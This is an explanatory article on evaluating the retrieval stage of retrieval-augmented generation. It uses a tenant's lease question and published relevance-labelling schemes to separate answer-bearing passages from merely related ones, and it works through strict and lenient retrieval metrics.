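# Telling passages that contain the answer from passages on the same topic when evaluating retrieval-augmented generation

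## Why a passage on the right topic can still fail the question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using a collection of documents as well as what it learned in training. A search component finds passages that look useful for the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages included in its input. Developers use RAG when the knowledge they need is private, recent or specialised. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples.

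Poor passages usually lead to a poor answer, so people who build these systems evaluate the search component separately. To do that, they have to decide which passages it should have found. They usually choose passages that are relevant to the question, but "relevant" can mean either that a passage is about the question's topic or that it contains the answer. A search component can return passages that are mostly on topic but rarely contain the answer.

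### How the system produces an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks, the pieces that the system stores and retrieves as single units. Anthropic's 2024 guide *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives their usual size as no more than a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes a search service whose chunks are 800 tokens long by default. Neighbouring chunks share 400 tokens, so most sentences appear in two chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, which the system stores in a database. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.

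The retriever also converts the question into a vector and finds the chunks whose vectors are nearest. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. The keyword search often uses BM25, a formula that scores a chunk higher for sharing words with the question, especially rare ones. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that scores each candidate chunk against the question and reorders the list. The result is a ranked list of the top k chunks, where the developer chooses k. OpenAI's service returns at most ten by default. The system puts these chunks and the question into a prompt, and a language model, called the reader, writes the answer from them.

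The reader receives nothing from the collection beyond that list. In newer systems the model can act as an agent and decide whether to search, what to search for and how often, so it can search again after a bad result. Tang and colleagues point out that these systems keep the same stages and change only their schedule. Each search still returns a list of chunks that may or may not contain the answer.

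### A question about a lease

Suppose a letting agency runs an assistant for its tenants that searches the agency's standard lease, the building rules, and several years of forms and guidance letters. (A lease alone would hardly need retrieval. In 2024, Anthropic advised putting the whole collection into the prompt if it was under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages.) A tenant asks, "How much notice must a tenant give before moving out?" Here are three of the chunks, much shortened.

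| Chunk | Text | What it offers for this question | Kind of passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term clause | Either party may end this lease by informing the other in writing at least 60 days in advance. | The answer, 60 days | Answer-bearing |
| Delivery clause | A tenant must give notice in writing and must hand it to the building manager or send it by registered mail. | How to deliver notice, but no period | Related |
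| Parking clause | Each apartment comes with one parking space. Visitors park on the street. | Nothing | Irrelevant |

An answer-bearing passage lets a person or model answer the question, or an explicit main part of it, without any other passage. A related passage is on the same topic as the question but does not answer it. An irrelevant passage has nothing to do with the question. The labels depend on the question as well as the passage, so a passage's label can change when the question does. If the tenant had asked how to deliver notice, the delivery clause would be answer-bearing and the term clause only related. If the tenant had asked how much notice to give and how to deliver it, both clauses would be answer-bearing, because each would answer a main part of the question.

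A keyword search for the original question ranks the delivery clause first, because that clause contains five of the question's ten words (a, tenant, must, give, notice). The term clause, which has the answer, contains none of the ten, because it uses "informing" and "either party" where the tenant wrote "notice" and "tenant". It therefore ranks no higher than the clause about parking.

Embeddings exist partly to fix this. OpenAI's guide compares the question "When did we go to the moon?" with three sentences that happen to match the three kinds of passage. One dates the first lunar landing to July 1969, one names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon, and one is about eating a moon cake. Scoring by shared words ranks the moon cake sentence highest and gives the sentence with the date a zero, but scoring by embedding similarity reverses the order.

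That is an easy case, though. An embedding score measures how close two texts are in meaning, not whether the chunk contains the fact needed to answer the question. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about which supplier had deliveries overdue by more than two weeks in the third quarter of 2023. A table for that quarter contains the answer. A very similar table covers other quarters and includes a delay of 14 days, which is close in meaning to "two weeks" but belongs to the wrong period. The retriever scores the table with the answer at 0.88 and the table without it at 0.89.

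*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) shows some of the reasons, using pairs of texts constructed to test embedding models such as Contriever. The models tended to score a text higher if it was short, repeated the name in the question, spelled that name in exactly the same way, or had the matching words early. For one pair, the question is who published the video game Assassin's Creed Unity. One text repeats the title three times and mentions mixed reviews but names no publisher. The other names Ubisoft as the publisher, in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. The first text scores higher. The delivery clause has some of the same advantages over the term clause, because it opens with the tenant's own words, while in a real lease the 60 days might appear near the end of a long chunk on renewals and deposits.

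Systems may rank the two clauses differently, and a good embedding model may well put the term clause first. If k is ten, a clause in second place still reaches the reader. But the agency's collection also holds reminder letters about notice, a form for giving notice and a page on what happens to the deposit after notice, and chunks like these can take up all ten places. The reader's prompt is then full of text about notice but doesn't contain the number. The reader can decline to answer or produce a number from somewhere else, perhaps the 30 days found in other leases. Some related passages make a wrong answer more likely than if the reader had no passage at all.

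### Testing retrieval apart from the answer

If the assistant tells the tenant "30 days", the mistake has at least two possible causes. The term clause may never have reached the reader, or the reader may have received it and not used it. These problems need different fixes, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which one occurred. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about software that rewrites the user's question before the search. After a bad rewrite, the system still returns an answer, but the answer is weaker and doesn't show where the problem arose. A correct answer can be uninformative too, because the reader may produce the fact from its training without using the passages, though this is less likely for a question about a private lease than for one about the moon landing.

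For this reason, evaluators score the ranked list by itself. The practice comes from information retrieval, particularly the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. Soboroff's *Overview of TREC 2021* describes the three parts of a test collection: a set of documents, a set of information needs, and relevance judgments, which record the documents a system should retrieve for each need. For the agency, these would be its chunks, a sample of tenants' questions, and a list of which chunks are correct for which questions. The evaluator runs the retriever on the questions, without the reader, and compares the retrieved chunks with the list.

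TREC's evaluation of retrieval-augmented systems separates retrieval from writing. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks teams could enter. The retrieval task asked only for a ranked list of 100 chunks per question. For the writing task, the organisers supplied the ranked list so that retrieval was the same for everyone. Another task covered the whole system, from search to finished answer.

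Such a test depends mostly on its relevance judgments, which practitioners call qrels. In the plain format that NIST uses, each line of the qrels file holds a question number, a field that is almost always zero, a document number and a label. In the early collections, the label was 1 for relevant or 0 for not relevant. A passage that the file lists as correct for a question is a gold passage.

If the term clause and the delivery clause both score 1, the test can't show which one answers the tenant's question. Two retrievers that each return a single chunk would both get full marks if one returned the term clause and the other the delivery clause, even though only the first retriever's reader could answer "60 days".

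Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, encountered this problem while building a test of retrieval from maternal-health guidelines. One query asked for alternative dosages of iron and folic acid supplements. One chunk gave the exact substitute formulation in milligrams, another gave dosing instructions along with storage advice, and a third discussed encouraging patients to keep taking their tablets but never stated a dose. Under Ren's first labelling scheme, which in effect offered only relevant or not relevant, all three counted as equally relevant, though they would not be equally useful to a midwife who needs the dose. Ren replaced the scheme with a graded scale, as TREC and others have done.

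### Two older ideas of relevance

The single label suited the task for which NIST designed it. Under the working definition in NIST's *Data* (2000), an assessor imagines writing a report on the topic, and a document is relevant if the assessor would use information from it in the report, however small the useful part is. Soboroff describes the typical user behind this kind of test as a researcher doing a literature search in a library. Such a researcher reads many documents and combines a little from each. Somebody writing a report on notice under the agency's lease would want the delivery clause as much as the term clause, and a search engine that found both would deserve credit for both. This kind of relevance is called topical relevance, meaning that the document is about the subject.

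Question answering introduced a narrower standard, answer containment. In 1999, TREC opened a track in which systems had to return a short snippet of text containing the answer to a question, instead of a list of documents. The delivery clause fails this standard because it doesn't contain a notice period.

Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, distinguish two meanings of relevance. In question-answering benchmarks, relevance is a yes-or-no measure of whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer. In document search, it is the topical overlap between the query and the document, as judged by human assessors. Retrieval-augmented systems take their search methods, and often their test data, from document search, but the model that reads the results has to answer a question. A person searching can follow up a related document: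 a tenant who found the delivery clause would turn the page and look for the term clause. A model that receives one fixed list cannot do that, and an agent can do it only by searching again. Long before retrieval-augmented generation, critics of the TREC method objected that topical similarity is not the same as usefulness, an objection NIST records in its own slides on the subject. The objection is stronger when the list is used by a model with no other access to the documents.

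Topical relevance is still useful for testing such a system. For an open request, such as "What should I know about giving notice?", being on topic is nearly the same as containing an answer, because almost anything on the topic answers part of the question. Topical relevance also helps a developer find the cause of failures, since a retriever that returns only parking rules has a different fault from one that returns the delivery clause.

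### What an evaluator has to decide

Anyone who sets up or judges a test like this must make three decisions, and people who publish retrieval scores do not always make clear what they decided.

One choice the agency has to make is what counts as a success. It may credit only the term clause, or it may also give the delivery clause full or partial credit. The same ranked lists will get different scores under each rule, and the choice may change which of two retrievers scores higher.

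The agency must also choose who assigns the labels. At NIST, trained assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, write the topics and judge the documents. Even so, Soboroff notes that judgments differ between assessors, and that the same assessor's judgments differ over time. Ren used a language model as the judge, which makes labelling affordable on a scale that no team of assessors could manage, but the model, like a retriever, can mistake a passage on the right topic for one that answers the question. Some labels come from the way the questions were made. Ren had a model write each query from a particular chunk, then counted that chunk as a known correct passage for the query.

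The remaining decision is how complete the list of correct passages has to be. Ren's collection has 63,650 chunks and 3,185 queries, or about 203 million pairs, which is too many to label in full. The standard shortcut is to pool the top results of several retrievers and label only those passages. Most scoring then treats every unjudged passage as irrelevant. NIST calls a set of judgments "complete" when assessors have judged enough results to assume that they have found most of the relevant documents.

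The letting agency's list of correct chunks could easily have a gap. Suppose the term clause is the only chunk on it, but a guidance letter elsewhere in the collection also tells tenants to allow 60 days. A retriever that returns the letter has given the reader all it needs, yet the test records a miss. The same can happen when chunks overlap, because the sentence with the 60 days may appear in two chunks when only one is on the list. How much an omission matters depends on what counts as correct. One omission matters little if every chunk about notice counts, since the list may have a dozen entries, but if only chunks with the notice period count, there may be just two, and leaving one out removes half the list.

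## Defining the labels and assigning them to chunks

The letting agency cannot know whether its list of correct chunks is missing any until it writes down what qualifies a chunk for it. That rule is a label scheme, a set of grades with a way to tell each grade from the next. The agency does not need to invent one, because NIST's assessors used a scale for five years that separates passages that are only on topic from passages that contain the answer.

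### The TREC scale, and a test at each boundary

The TREC Deep Learning track, a shared evaluation of search methods that ran from 2019 to 2023, used this scale throughout. The scale appears in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020), and Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) describe the final round in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*.

| Grade | TREC's name | Meaning | Kind of passage |
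|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfectly relevant | Devoted to the query, with the exact answer | Answer-bearing |
| 2 | Highly relevant | Some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | Answer-bearing |
| 1 | Related | On the subject, without an answer | Related |
| 0 | Irrelevant | No connection with the query | Irrelevant |

Some metrics need binary relevance labels, so graded labels have to be converted using a cut-off. Craswell and colleagues counted grades 2 and 3 as relevant for passages, but also counted grade 1 for whole documents. Anyone who reuses a file of graded labels therefore has to find out which cut-off goes with it before computing these metrics.

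Counting related passages as correct would roughly double the number of correct passages in the test set that Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) built for *Judging the Judges*. The set has 4,423 labelled pairs of query and passage, drawn from 25 of the 2023 queries. Of these pairs, 1,233 have grade 1, which marks related passages, and 1,185 have one of the two answer grades.

The names of the grades can also mislead. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) used a language model to re-judge passages from the 2021 track, and changed "Related" to "Relevant" in the prompt because "Related" is an unusual name for a relevance grade and the model sometimes wrote "Relevant" anyway. But in a file with only two labels, "relevant" means the passage is correct. A name such as "on topic, no answer" is harder to misread.

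People have the most trouble telling related passages from answer-bearing ones. In *TripJudge* (2022), 135 computer science students graded results from a health search engine as Wrong, Topic, Partial or Perfect. They complained mainly that they could hardly tell Topic from Partial. On average, they took 39 seconds to decide on Wrong, 47 on Topic and 54 on Partial. *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020) uses the same four label names, but it also required annotators to select the words that made a text Partial or Perfect. This is a good test because if an annotator can find no words to select, the passage is probably on the topic but doesn't contain the answer.

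With that test, a labeller can place any chunk by asking these questions in order:

1. From this chunk alone, can I write down the answer to the question, or to a part that the question names? If so, the chunk is answer-bearing, and I copy the words that give the answer.
2. If not, does the chunk deal with the particular thing the question asks about? If so, it is related. If it shares only the general field, it is irrelevant.
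3. If the chunk is answer-bearing, do the copied words give the whole answer clearly? If so it gets TREC's grade 3, and otherwise grade 2.

In the lease example, the labeller can copy "at least 60 days in advance" from the term clause but nothing from the delivery clause. The parking clause is related only by the general subject of tenancy. An agency that plans to use only strict scoring can leave out question 3.

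### Two schemes from 2026

Hattori (2026), in *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG*, labelled chunks of one person's history on LINE, a messaging app, for an assistant meant to answer questions about its user's past. The history contained 358,896 messages in 22,329 chunks. A chunk got grade 2, "primary gold", if it supported the whole answer or an explicit major part of it on its own. It got grade 1 if it held supporting information, such as a date, a person or some background, but could not establish the main answer. All other chunks got 0. Across 100 questions, 144 chunks got grade 2 and 45 got grade 1.

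Hattori's grade 2 matches the definition of an answer-bearing passage almost word for word, but the middle grade is narrower than TREC's. Suppose the user asks what time they agreed to meet a friend on Friday. A chunk in which the two complain about last month's meeting would get a 1 from TREC because it is on the topic, but a 0 under Hattori's definitions because it provides no support for an answer. The figure of 45 therefore does not show that related passages are rare in chat histories. Hattori also started from 910 candidates that an AI tool and follow-up searches had found as possible evidence, a process that favours useful chunks. The labels are suited to testing whether a retriever finds answers, but would be of little use for measuring how often it returns passages that are on the topic but don't contain the answer.

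Hattori reviewed 108 questions and dropped eight for which no chunk could receive grade 2. Recall would be undefined for those questions, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. This filter may also remove questions whose answers are scattered over several conversations.

Ren's maternal-health benchmark, mamaretrieval, replaces the single grade with a formula:

score = D1 × (D2 + D3 + D4)

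D1 is 1 if the chunk addresses the query's clinical problem in the same context. Otherwise D1 is 0, and so is the total score. D2, D3 and D4 each run from 0 to 2. D2 measures how much clinical content the chunk has. D3 measures how specific its guidance is, so "give a uterotonic" (a drug that makes the womb contract) scores 1, and an exact dose and route score 2. D4 measures density, the share of the text that is directly useful for the query, with under a quarter scoring 0 and over three quarters scoring 2. The total runs from 0 to 6.

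For the query about alternative dosages of iron and folic acid, Ren's judge gave these scores to four chunks, all of them on topic:

| Chunk | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote with the exact substitute tablet, in milligrams | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dosing instructions mixed with supply and storage advice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Advice on encouraging patients to take their tablets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
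| Comment on the cost of intermittent supplements | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ren's first rubric could not separate the top three chunks because all of them are on topic, meaningful and broadly actionable, as most passages about supplements in a clinical guideline would be. In effect, the rubric tested whether a chunk was good guideline text on the right subject, without checking whether it gave the dose.

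The new rubric ranks these four sensibly, but it still doesn't test for an answer. Under its prompt, the judge scores D2 independently of whether the chunk answers the query, and the definition of D3 doesn't mention the query. The advice on taking tablets therefore earns two points without stating a dose. In the worst case, a chunk is on the right clinical problem, but its rich content and exact instructions are all about some other aspect of it. That chunk scores 1 × (2 + 2 + 0) = 4. Ren's lenient cut-off is a score of 3, so it would count as correct.

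One of the examples in Ren's prompt comes close to this. The query asks which clinical signs and laboratory findings indicate severe pre-eclampsia and HELLP syndrome, a dangerous liver disorder of pregnancy. The chunk defines the syndrome without giving any diagnostic thresholds and scores 4, with no points for guidance. One could defend the score because the definition mentions a low platelet count and raised liver enzymes, which is arguably half an answer. But a chunk with no answer at all can also score 4, so the total doesn't show whether a chunk contains part of the answer.

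Ren's strict cut-off of 5 is safer. D2 and D3 add up to 4 at most, so a chunk that reaches 5 must have at least one point for density, meaning the judge rated at least a quarter of it directly useful. This protection depends on how narrowly the judge interprets "directly useful". Another example in the prompt gives full marks to the World Health Organization's standard daily dose, although the query asks for alternative dosages. The strict cut-off also excludes some real answers. A long chunk that gives an exact dose in one sentence gets no points for density, so it scores at most 4. A perfect definition of HELLP syndrome would also score at most 4, even if the query asked only for that definition, because definitions earn no points for guidance.

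All four of Ren's qualities are worth recording, since a midwife may well care about them. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a chunk contains the answer should add a separate yes-or-no field for that and use it for strict scoring. D1 is also worth keeping separate from the total, because without it the comment on costs, which is on topic, gets the same 0 as a chunk about another disease.

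### Why finding the answer string is not enough

Searching each chunk for the text of the known answer takes much less work. It needs no labeller, and many question-answering test sets come with answers but no labelled passages. The method produces both false positives and false negatives. For the tenant's question, a search for "60 days" would match a clause giving tenants 60 days to report a fault and miss a letter that asks for "sixty days' notice".

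Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared labels from string matching with labels from GPT-5.1, which judged whether each chunk had enough evidence to answer the question. The two sets of labels agreed on 78% of chunks. String matching produced false matches when the answer appeared without the fact in question, as in lists and biographical notes, and it missed chunks that expressed the answer through paraphrases, aliases or indirect descriptions. The 78% measures agreement between two automatic methods, and GPT-5.1 will have been wrong about some of the chunks on which they disagreed.

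Matching chunks against hand-written strings is no safer. In the first versions of the work that became *Upgrade the Retriever First*, Mangla (2026) counted a chunk as relevant if it contained the first 60 characters of any of several such strings. Some of the strings were common words that matched a large share of the chunks. Mangla has since declared those results invalid, for this and other reasons.

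String matching is especially risky for testing embedding models, because some of them also seem to favour passages that contain the expected answer. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers on questions such as which country Mukul Roy is a citizen of. One passage, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", gave the right kind of fact with an unexpected answer. The other, "Mukul Roy died in India", contained the expected answer but was about a different fact. The retrievers ranked the second passage higher in 37% to 65% of such pairs, and a string test would count each of those errors as a success. The experimenters used artificial sentences and chose cases where the model already favoured the expected answer, so the rates in ordinary use will differ.

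For a separate analysis of real passages, Avigad and colleagues used labels that distinguish containing the answer string from answering the question. A language model recorded whether each passage contained the expected answer, contained another accepted answer, expressed the relation in the question, and answered the question. It also chose one main category for the passage and gave a short reason. The categories include passages that contain the answer in the wrong relation, passages that are only on the same topic, and passages that answer the question with something not on the list of accepted answers.

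The agency could use the same fields. A chunk that contains "60 days" but doesn't answer the question would then show up as a near miss, and string matching could still help find candidates to label.

### Settling the hard cases

For a question with two parts, such as how much notice to give and how to deliver it, Hattori's rule gives grade 2 to a chunk that answers either part. The human annotators in *ragR* (2026) likewise marked a chunk as useful even if it supported only part of a multipart answer. *ViDoRe V3* (2026) gives a middle grade to pages that contain some but not all of the information the answer requires.

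A middle grade works as long as it is only for chunks that answer part of the question. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026) defines it to cover any chunk with related information that is incomplete for the query's purpose. Under that definition, the delivery clause would get the middle grade for the two-part question, where it supplies half the answer, and also for the question about the notice period alone, where it supplies none. A better rule is that something counts as a part if the labeller can turn it into a question using the original question's words. The label should also record which part the chunk answers, so that a later check of the whole retrieved set can show whether every part is answered.

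A question that depends on a chain of facts needs different treatment, because it doesn't name the links. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice to give in the building with the roof garden. One chunk places the roof garden at Elm House, and another gives the notice period for Elm House as 90 days. Neither chunk answers the question without the other. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for agents that research hard questions over many searches, has one list of evidence documents, which support a clue in the question, and another of gold documents, which contain the final answer. *RIVO* (2026) uses the same division. The 90-day chunk is gold under this convention, but a reader given only that chunk could not tell that it was about the right building.

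For a test of single passages, both chunks are labeled related, with an extra mark for a necessary link so that nobody later treats it as a distractor. The question should go into a test of whole sets of passages. Similarly, when the annotators for *RIVO* collected misleading documents, they first removed every document that supported a clue.

A chunk with an outdated answer can pass the answer test. For example, an old letter in the agency's files may give the notice period as 30 days, which is the kind of fact the tenant wants. The question therefore needs a written scope, such as the current standard lease. The labeller should label a chunk that answers outside that scope as related and record the wrong answer it gives, because the reader could easily repeat that answer to the tenant.

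Ren checks the scope at the topic gate instead, so a chunk about blood pressure at antenatal visits scores 0 for a query about how often to take a mother's blood pressure after birth. The chunk deserves no credit, but scoring it 0 puts a dangerous near miss in the same class as text about an unrelated illness.

If two current documents contradict each other, both are answer-bearing until the agency decides which one governs. The other document's label then changes to "related". Until the agency decides, the question should stay out of the scored test because there is no correct answer to compare with.

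Some questions are ambiguous. "How much notice is required?" could be about a tenant leaving, a landlord ending the lease or a plumber visiting. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) give labellers a set of accepted answers for each query and count a chunk as relevant if it supports at least one. This works for the agency if it lists the accepted readings before labelling starts and notes which reading each chunk answers. If there are too many readings to list, it should rewrite the question or drop it. NIST's assessors could also reject queries that were difficult to understand.

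Labelling schemes differ most on answers that have to be inferred. Chang and colleagues used a prompt that tells the model not to infer anything. *BrowseComp-Plus* allows inference, so if the answer is 7, an author's web page listing seven publications can be gold even if the number doesn't appear on it. Banning all inference would exclude good passages. For example, if a guidance letter says that tenants who give notice on 10 March can leave on 9 May at the earliest, a reader can work out from the dates that the notice period is 60 days.

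A workable rule is to allow inferences that need only counting, arithmetic or everyday knowledge, and to exclude those that need specialist knowledge or another document. The annotators' instructions in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* similarly exclude snippets whose connection to the query depends on domain knowledge. In a specialist field, the rule should depend on what the intended reader knows, since a midwife can make inferences that a computer science student can't.

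### Showing the labeller a reference answer

Labelling is easier with a reference answer. A labeller who knows the answer is "60 days" can check a long chunk quickly and will notice that the old letter is wrong. The prompt from Chang and colleagues contains only the question and the chunk, so a chunk that clearly states a wrong answer can be labelled as containing the answer. Reference answers also help labellers who don't know the field and make two labellers more likely to agree.

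A labeller who knows the answer may read it into the text. A clause requiring "the usual period" of notice looks like an answer to someone who knows that the usual period is 60 days, but the clause alone does not give the reader the number of days. A reference can also be incomplete or out of date, so the labeller may reject a correct chunk because it does not match. Avigad and colleagues reduce this risk with their category for answers that are not on the list.

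The agency can get most of the benefit by splitting the task into two steps. The labeller first sees only the question and the chunk, and writes down the answer the chunk gives, if any. The labeller then sees the reference and records whether the two match. A mismatch goes to someone who can decide whether the chunk or the reference is wrong. This takes more time per chunk, but most chunks will give no answer and never reach the second step.

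### Keeping the labels when the chunks change

Developers often change how they split documents into chunks, which may invalidate labels assigned to particular chunks. Ren identifies each chunk by a code computed from its text. When the system that uses the guidelines switched to a new embedding model, the text stayed the same, so every label still applied. If the chunk boundaries had moved, the codes would have changed and Ren would have had to run the labelling again.

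The agency can store the words that the labeller copied for question 1 as a span, with the document's version and the positions where the words start and end. Software can then find which chunks contain the span, however the document is split.

Labeling chunks by a marked span requires a rule for chunks that contain only part of it. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) counts a chunk as relevant if it covers at least half of the span, or if at least 80% of the chunk lies inside the span. The second condition helps when the span is long, because a small chunk might lie entirely inside it without covering half. Mangla's current method considers all the retrieved chunks together and counts an evidence paragraph as retrieved if at least half of its five-word sequences appear in them. Both methods compare only the document's own text, so headings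 or summaries that the system adds to a chunk can't make it count as correct.

An overlap rule can still accept a chunk that lacks the key fact. The shortened term clause reads "Either party may end this lease by informing the other in writing at least 60 days in advance." Suppose a new chunk boundary falls after "in writing". The chunk before the boundary has 69% of the span's 94 characters and passes the half-span rule, but it doesn't contain the number of days. The chunk after the boundary has the number but only 30% of the span, so it fails (unless nearly all of that chunk lies inside the span). It would be a poor answer anyway, because it doesn't mention ending the lease. It is safer to transfer a label automatically only when a chunk contains the whole span, and to send chunks with part of it back to a labeller. There should be few of these if the spans are short.

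A chunk can also lie entirely inside a long span and still miss the sentence that contains the answer. Mangla notes this problem with one of the two test collections in *Upgrade the Retriever First*, where the spans are whole sections of software documentation. The score therefore rewards retrieving text from the right section more than finding the exact text.

Spans also reveal duplicates. Hattori cut the chat history into windows of up to 42 messages, with six messages shared between neighbours, and counted both windows as gold when the same evidence fell in the overlap. A retriever that returned only one of them would give the reader everything it needed but could still score only half the recall. Copies in different documents have the same effect. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that *BrowseComp-Plus* repeats each answer in a median of two documents and a maximum of ten, although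 any one copy is enough.

The remedy is to group the copies and count each group once. *AtlasNav* (2026) does this for the 830 questions of *BrowseComp-Plus*. It defines 889 pieces of required evidence and accepts 1,753 text fragments, about two per piece. Retrieving any one of a piece's fragments counts as finding that piece. Grouping also makes the labels easier to extend, because adding a newly found copy to its group does not change the number of pieces a retriever has to find.

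Grouping can save labelling work too. In the 2023 Deep Learning track, assessors judged one passage from each cluster of near-duplicates, and the organisers copied its label to the rest. That would be risky for the letting agency, whose old and new leases may be identical except that one gives 30 days and the other 60. Software that compares whole passages would put them in one cluster, and the outdated lease would get the current lease's label. The agency should group chunks only if the text they share gives the same answer for the same lease.

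## Computing retrieval metrics under strict and lenient labels

Once its chunks are labelled, the agency can score each ranked list. Strict scoring counts only answer-bearing chunks as correct, and lenient scoring counts related chunks too. Both use the same labels, so computing both takes almost no extra work.

### Five metrics at k

Each metric looks only at the first k results for a question. Four of them need nothing more than correct or not correct:

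- Hit@k = 1 if any of the top k chunks is correct, otherwise 0
- Recall@k = correct chunks in the top k ÷ all correct chunks listed for the question
- Precision@k = correct chunks in the top k ÷ k
- Reciprocal rank@k = 1 ÷ the rank of the first correct chunk, or 0 if the top k has none

The evaluator computes each metric for every question and then averages over the questions. The average of Hit@k is the hit rate, and the mean reciprocal rank is usually abbreviated MRR. Recall here means gold recall, since the denominator counts only the chunks that someone has listed as gold.

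The fifth metric, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), works with grades. Each chunk earns a gain that depends on its label, and the gain shrinks the further down the list the chunk appears:

DCG@k = the sum, over ranks i from 1 to k, of gain(i) ÷ log2(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ the DCG@k of the best possible ordering of the labelled chunks

| Metric | With strict labels | With lenient labels |
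|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | How often does the reader receive an answer? | How often does it receive anything on the topic? |
| Recall | How much of the listed answer-bearing material did the retriever find? | How much of the listed material on the topic did it find? |
| Precision | What share of the reader's chunks contain an answer? | What share are on the topic? |
| Reciprocal rank | How far down is the first answer? | How far down is the first chunk on the topic? |
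| nDCG | How close is the list to one with all the answers at the top? | How close is it to one with all the chunks on the topic at the top? |

The usual form of nDCG is graded and falls between the last two. It gives a related chunk some credit, but less than a chunk that contains the answer.

Hit rate and recall can differ substantially even under the same labels. Hattori scored recall strictly, and the best retriever for the chat history reached 0.697 at k = 5. Its top five contained at least one answer-bearing chunk for 78 of the 100 questions, a strict hit rate of 0.78. The gap was wider for the 17 questions about habits, roles or long-running activities, whose evidence lay in several conversations. Nine of these had a hit, but average recall was only 0.345. If any one chunk answers the whole question, as with the tenant's notice period, hit rate better measures whether the reader has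 enough to answer. If the answer has to be assembled from several chunks, the reader may have only a fraction of it even when there is a hit.

Reciprocal rank tends to stop being useful under lenient labels, because almost any retriever can rank an on-topic result first. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a document-ranking task that counted even the lowest grade above irrelevant as correct. The best system by nDCG@10 scored 0.693 and had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.948. Another system scored only 0.625 on nDCG@10 but had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.944.

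### One question scored both ways

Suppose the agency's collection has two answer-bearing chunks for the question about the notice period: the term clause and the guidance letter that tells tenants to allow 60 days. It also has four related chunks: the delivery clause, the form for giving notice, a reminder letter and the page about deposits. Two retrievers return these lists, where A marks an answer-bearing chunk, R a related one and N an irrelevant one.

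| Rank | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery clause (R) | Term clause (A) |
| 2 | Notice form (R) | Parking clause (N) |
| 3 | Reminder letter (R) | Rules on pets (N) |
| 4 | Term clause (A) | Guidance letter (A) |
| 5 | Parking clause (N) | Laundry hours (N) |

Under strict scoring, two chunks are correct. X finds one, for a recall of 1/2, and Y finds both, for a recall of 2/2. Under lenient scoring, six chunks are correct. X finds four, for a recall of 4/6, and Y finds two, for a recall of 2/6.

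| Metric at k = 5 | X, strict | Y, strict | X, lenient | Y, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Y has higher recall and precision than X under strict scoring, but lower under lenient scoring. Y returned no related chunks, so its precision is the same either way, but its recall drops from 1.00 to 0.33 because lenient scoring also counts the four related chunks it left out as relevant. For a list of five, strict precision cannot exceed 0.40 because only two chunks in the collection contain the answer, and lenient recall cannot exceed 0.83 because six chunks are on the topic.

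Both lists include the 60 days, so in principle a reader could answer from either, and it is too early to conclude that Y is the better retriever for this tenant. But if the agency passed only three chunks to the reader, X's chunks would not contain the answer. X's strict hit would fall to 0, while its lenient hit would stay at 1.

### How many related chunks are worth one answer

To compute nDCG, the agency has to choose a gain for each label. The discounts for ranks 1 to 5 are 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. The best possible list of five has the two answers first, then three related chunks. The calculation below uses two common sets of gains, both of which give a related chunk 1 and an irrelevant chunk 0.

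| | An answer gains 2 | An answer gains 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DCG of X | 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 + (2 × 0.43) = 2.99 | 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 + (3 × 0.43) = 3.42 |
| DCG of Y | (2 × 1.00) + (2 × 0.43) = 2.86 | (3 × 1.00) + (3 × 0.43) = 4.29 |
| DCG of the best list | (2 × 1.00) + (2 × 0.63) + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 4.58 | (3 × 1.00) + (3 × 0.63) + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 6.21 |
| nDCG@5 of X | 2.99 ÷ 4.58 = 0.65 | 3.42 ÷ 6.21 = 0.55 |
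| nDCG@5 of Y | 2.86 ÷ 4.58 = 0.62 | 4.29 ÷ 6.21 = 0.69 |

X wins narrowly with the first choice, and Y wins clearly with the second. Nothing about the retrievers or the labels has changed.

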